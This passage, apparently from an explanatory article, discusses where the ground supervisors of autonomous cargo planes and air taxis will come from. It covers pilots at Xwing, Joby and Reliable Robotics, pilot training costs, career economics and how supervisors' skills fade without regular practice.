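The first supervisors will probably be experienced pilots. The pilots of Xwing's conventional cargo airline would have been natural candidates for the ground job, but it is unclear how many stayed after Joby bought the autonomy division. Military pilots are another source. In April 2023, four Air Force pilots took command of a Joby air taxi from the ground in California, as Tresslar (2023) reported in *Air Force pilots reach new program milestones*.

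Reliable Robotics set up its airline partly for this purpose. Jeff Drees, then its director of cargo strategy, said in AviationPros' *Reliable Robotics Announces New Cargo Airline Led by Industry Veterans* that flying cargo with crews first would lay "a solid foundation for the transition to remotely operated flights". Since the company's first certified product will keep a pilot on board, its pilots should have at least a year or so to learn the cockpit automation before any of them moves to a job on the ground.

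That experience will differ from ordinary flying because the pilot will monitor the system through a touchscreen, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026). Such flights are good preparation for supervising, but a pilot who had flown only this way would have little practice making decisions without the software.

Joby may have the largest future supply of potential supervisors. The company expects to train up to 250 pilots a year to fly its air taxis once its second simulator arrives. The course costs about $60,000, roughly half of what many other schools charge, according to Joby's Bonny Simi. Some of these pilots could later supervise aircraft from the ground, having recently flown the same short routes.

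But fewer people may want to start that career if they expect automation to end it. In 2020, the consultancy McKinsey calculated that five years as an air taxi pilot could be worth little or nothing financially after training costs, AOPA reported. Early-career pilots then earned about $40,000 to $60,000 a year. Experienced supervisors may also be hard to keep, since the Air Force has struggled to find enough remote pilots, partly because of heavy workloads and limited chances of promotion.

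If piloted cargo and air taxi flights decline, later recruits may never have flown. They would not need manual flying skills, but they would need the judgment that pilots develop by assessing storms from the cockpit and hearing controllers become busy. Wisk would have to teach them that judgment entirely on the ground.

A flying background would not protect the first generation's skills forever, though. Casner and colleagues conclude from earlier research that mental skills need frequent practice, however well people learned them. A pilot who moved to the ground in 2030 and rarely intervened could be quite rusty by 2035, despite thousands of flight hours. An operator would therefore need to give both groups regular practice, and could compare their simulator scores each year to see how much the flying experience still helped.
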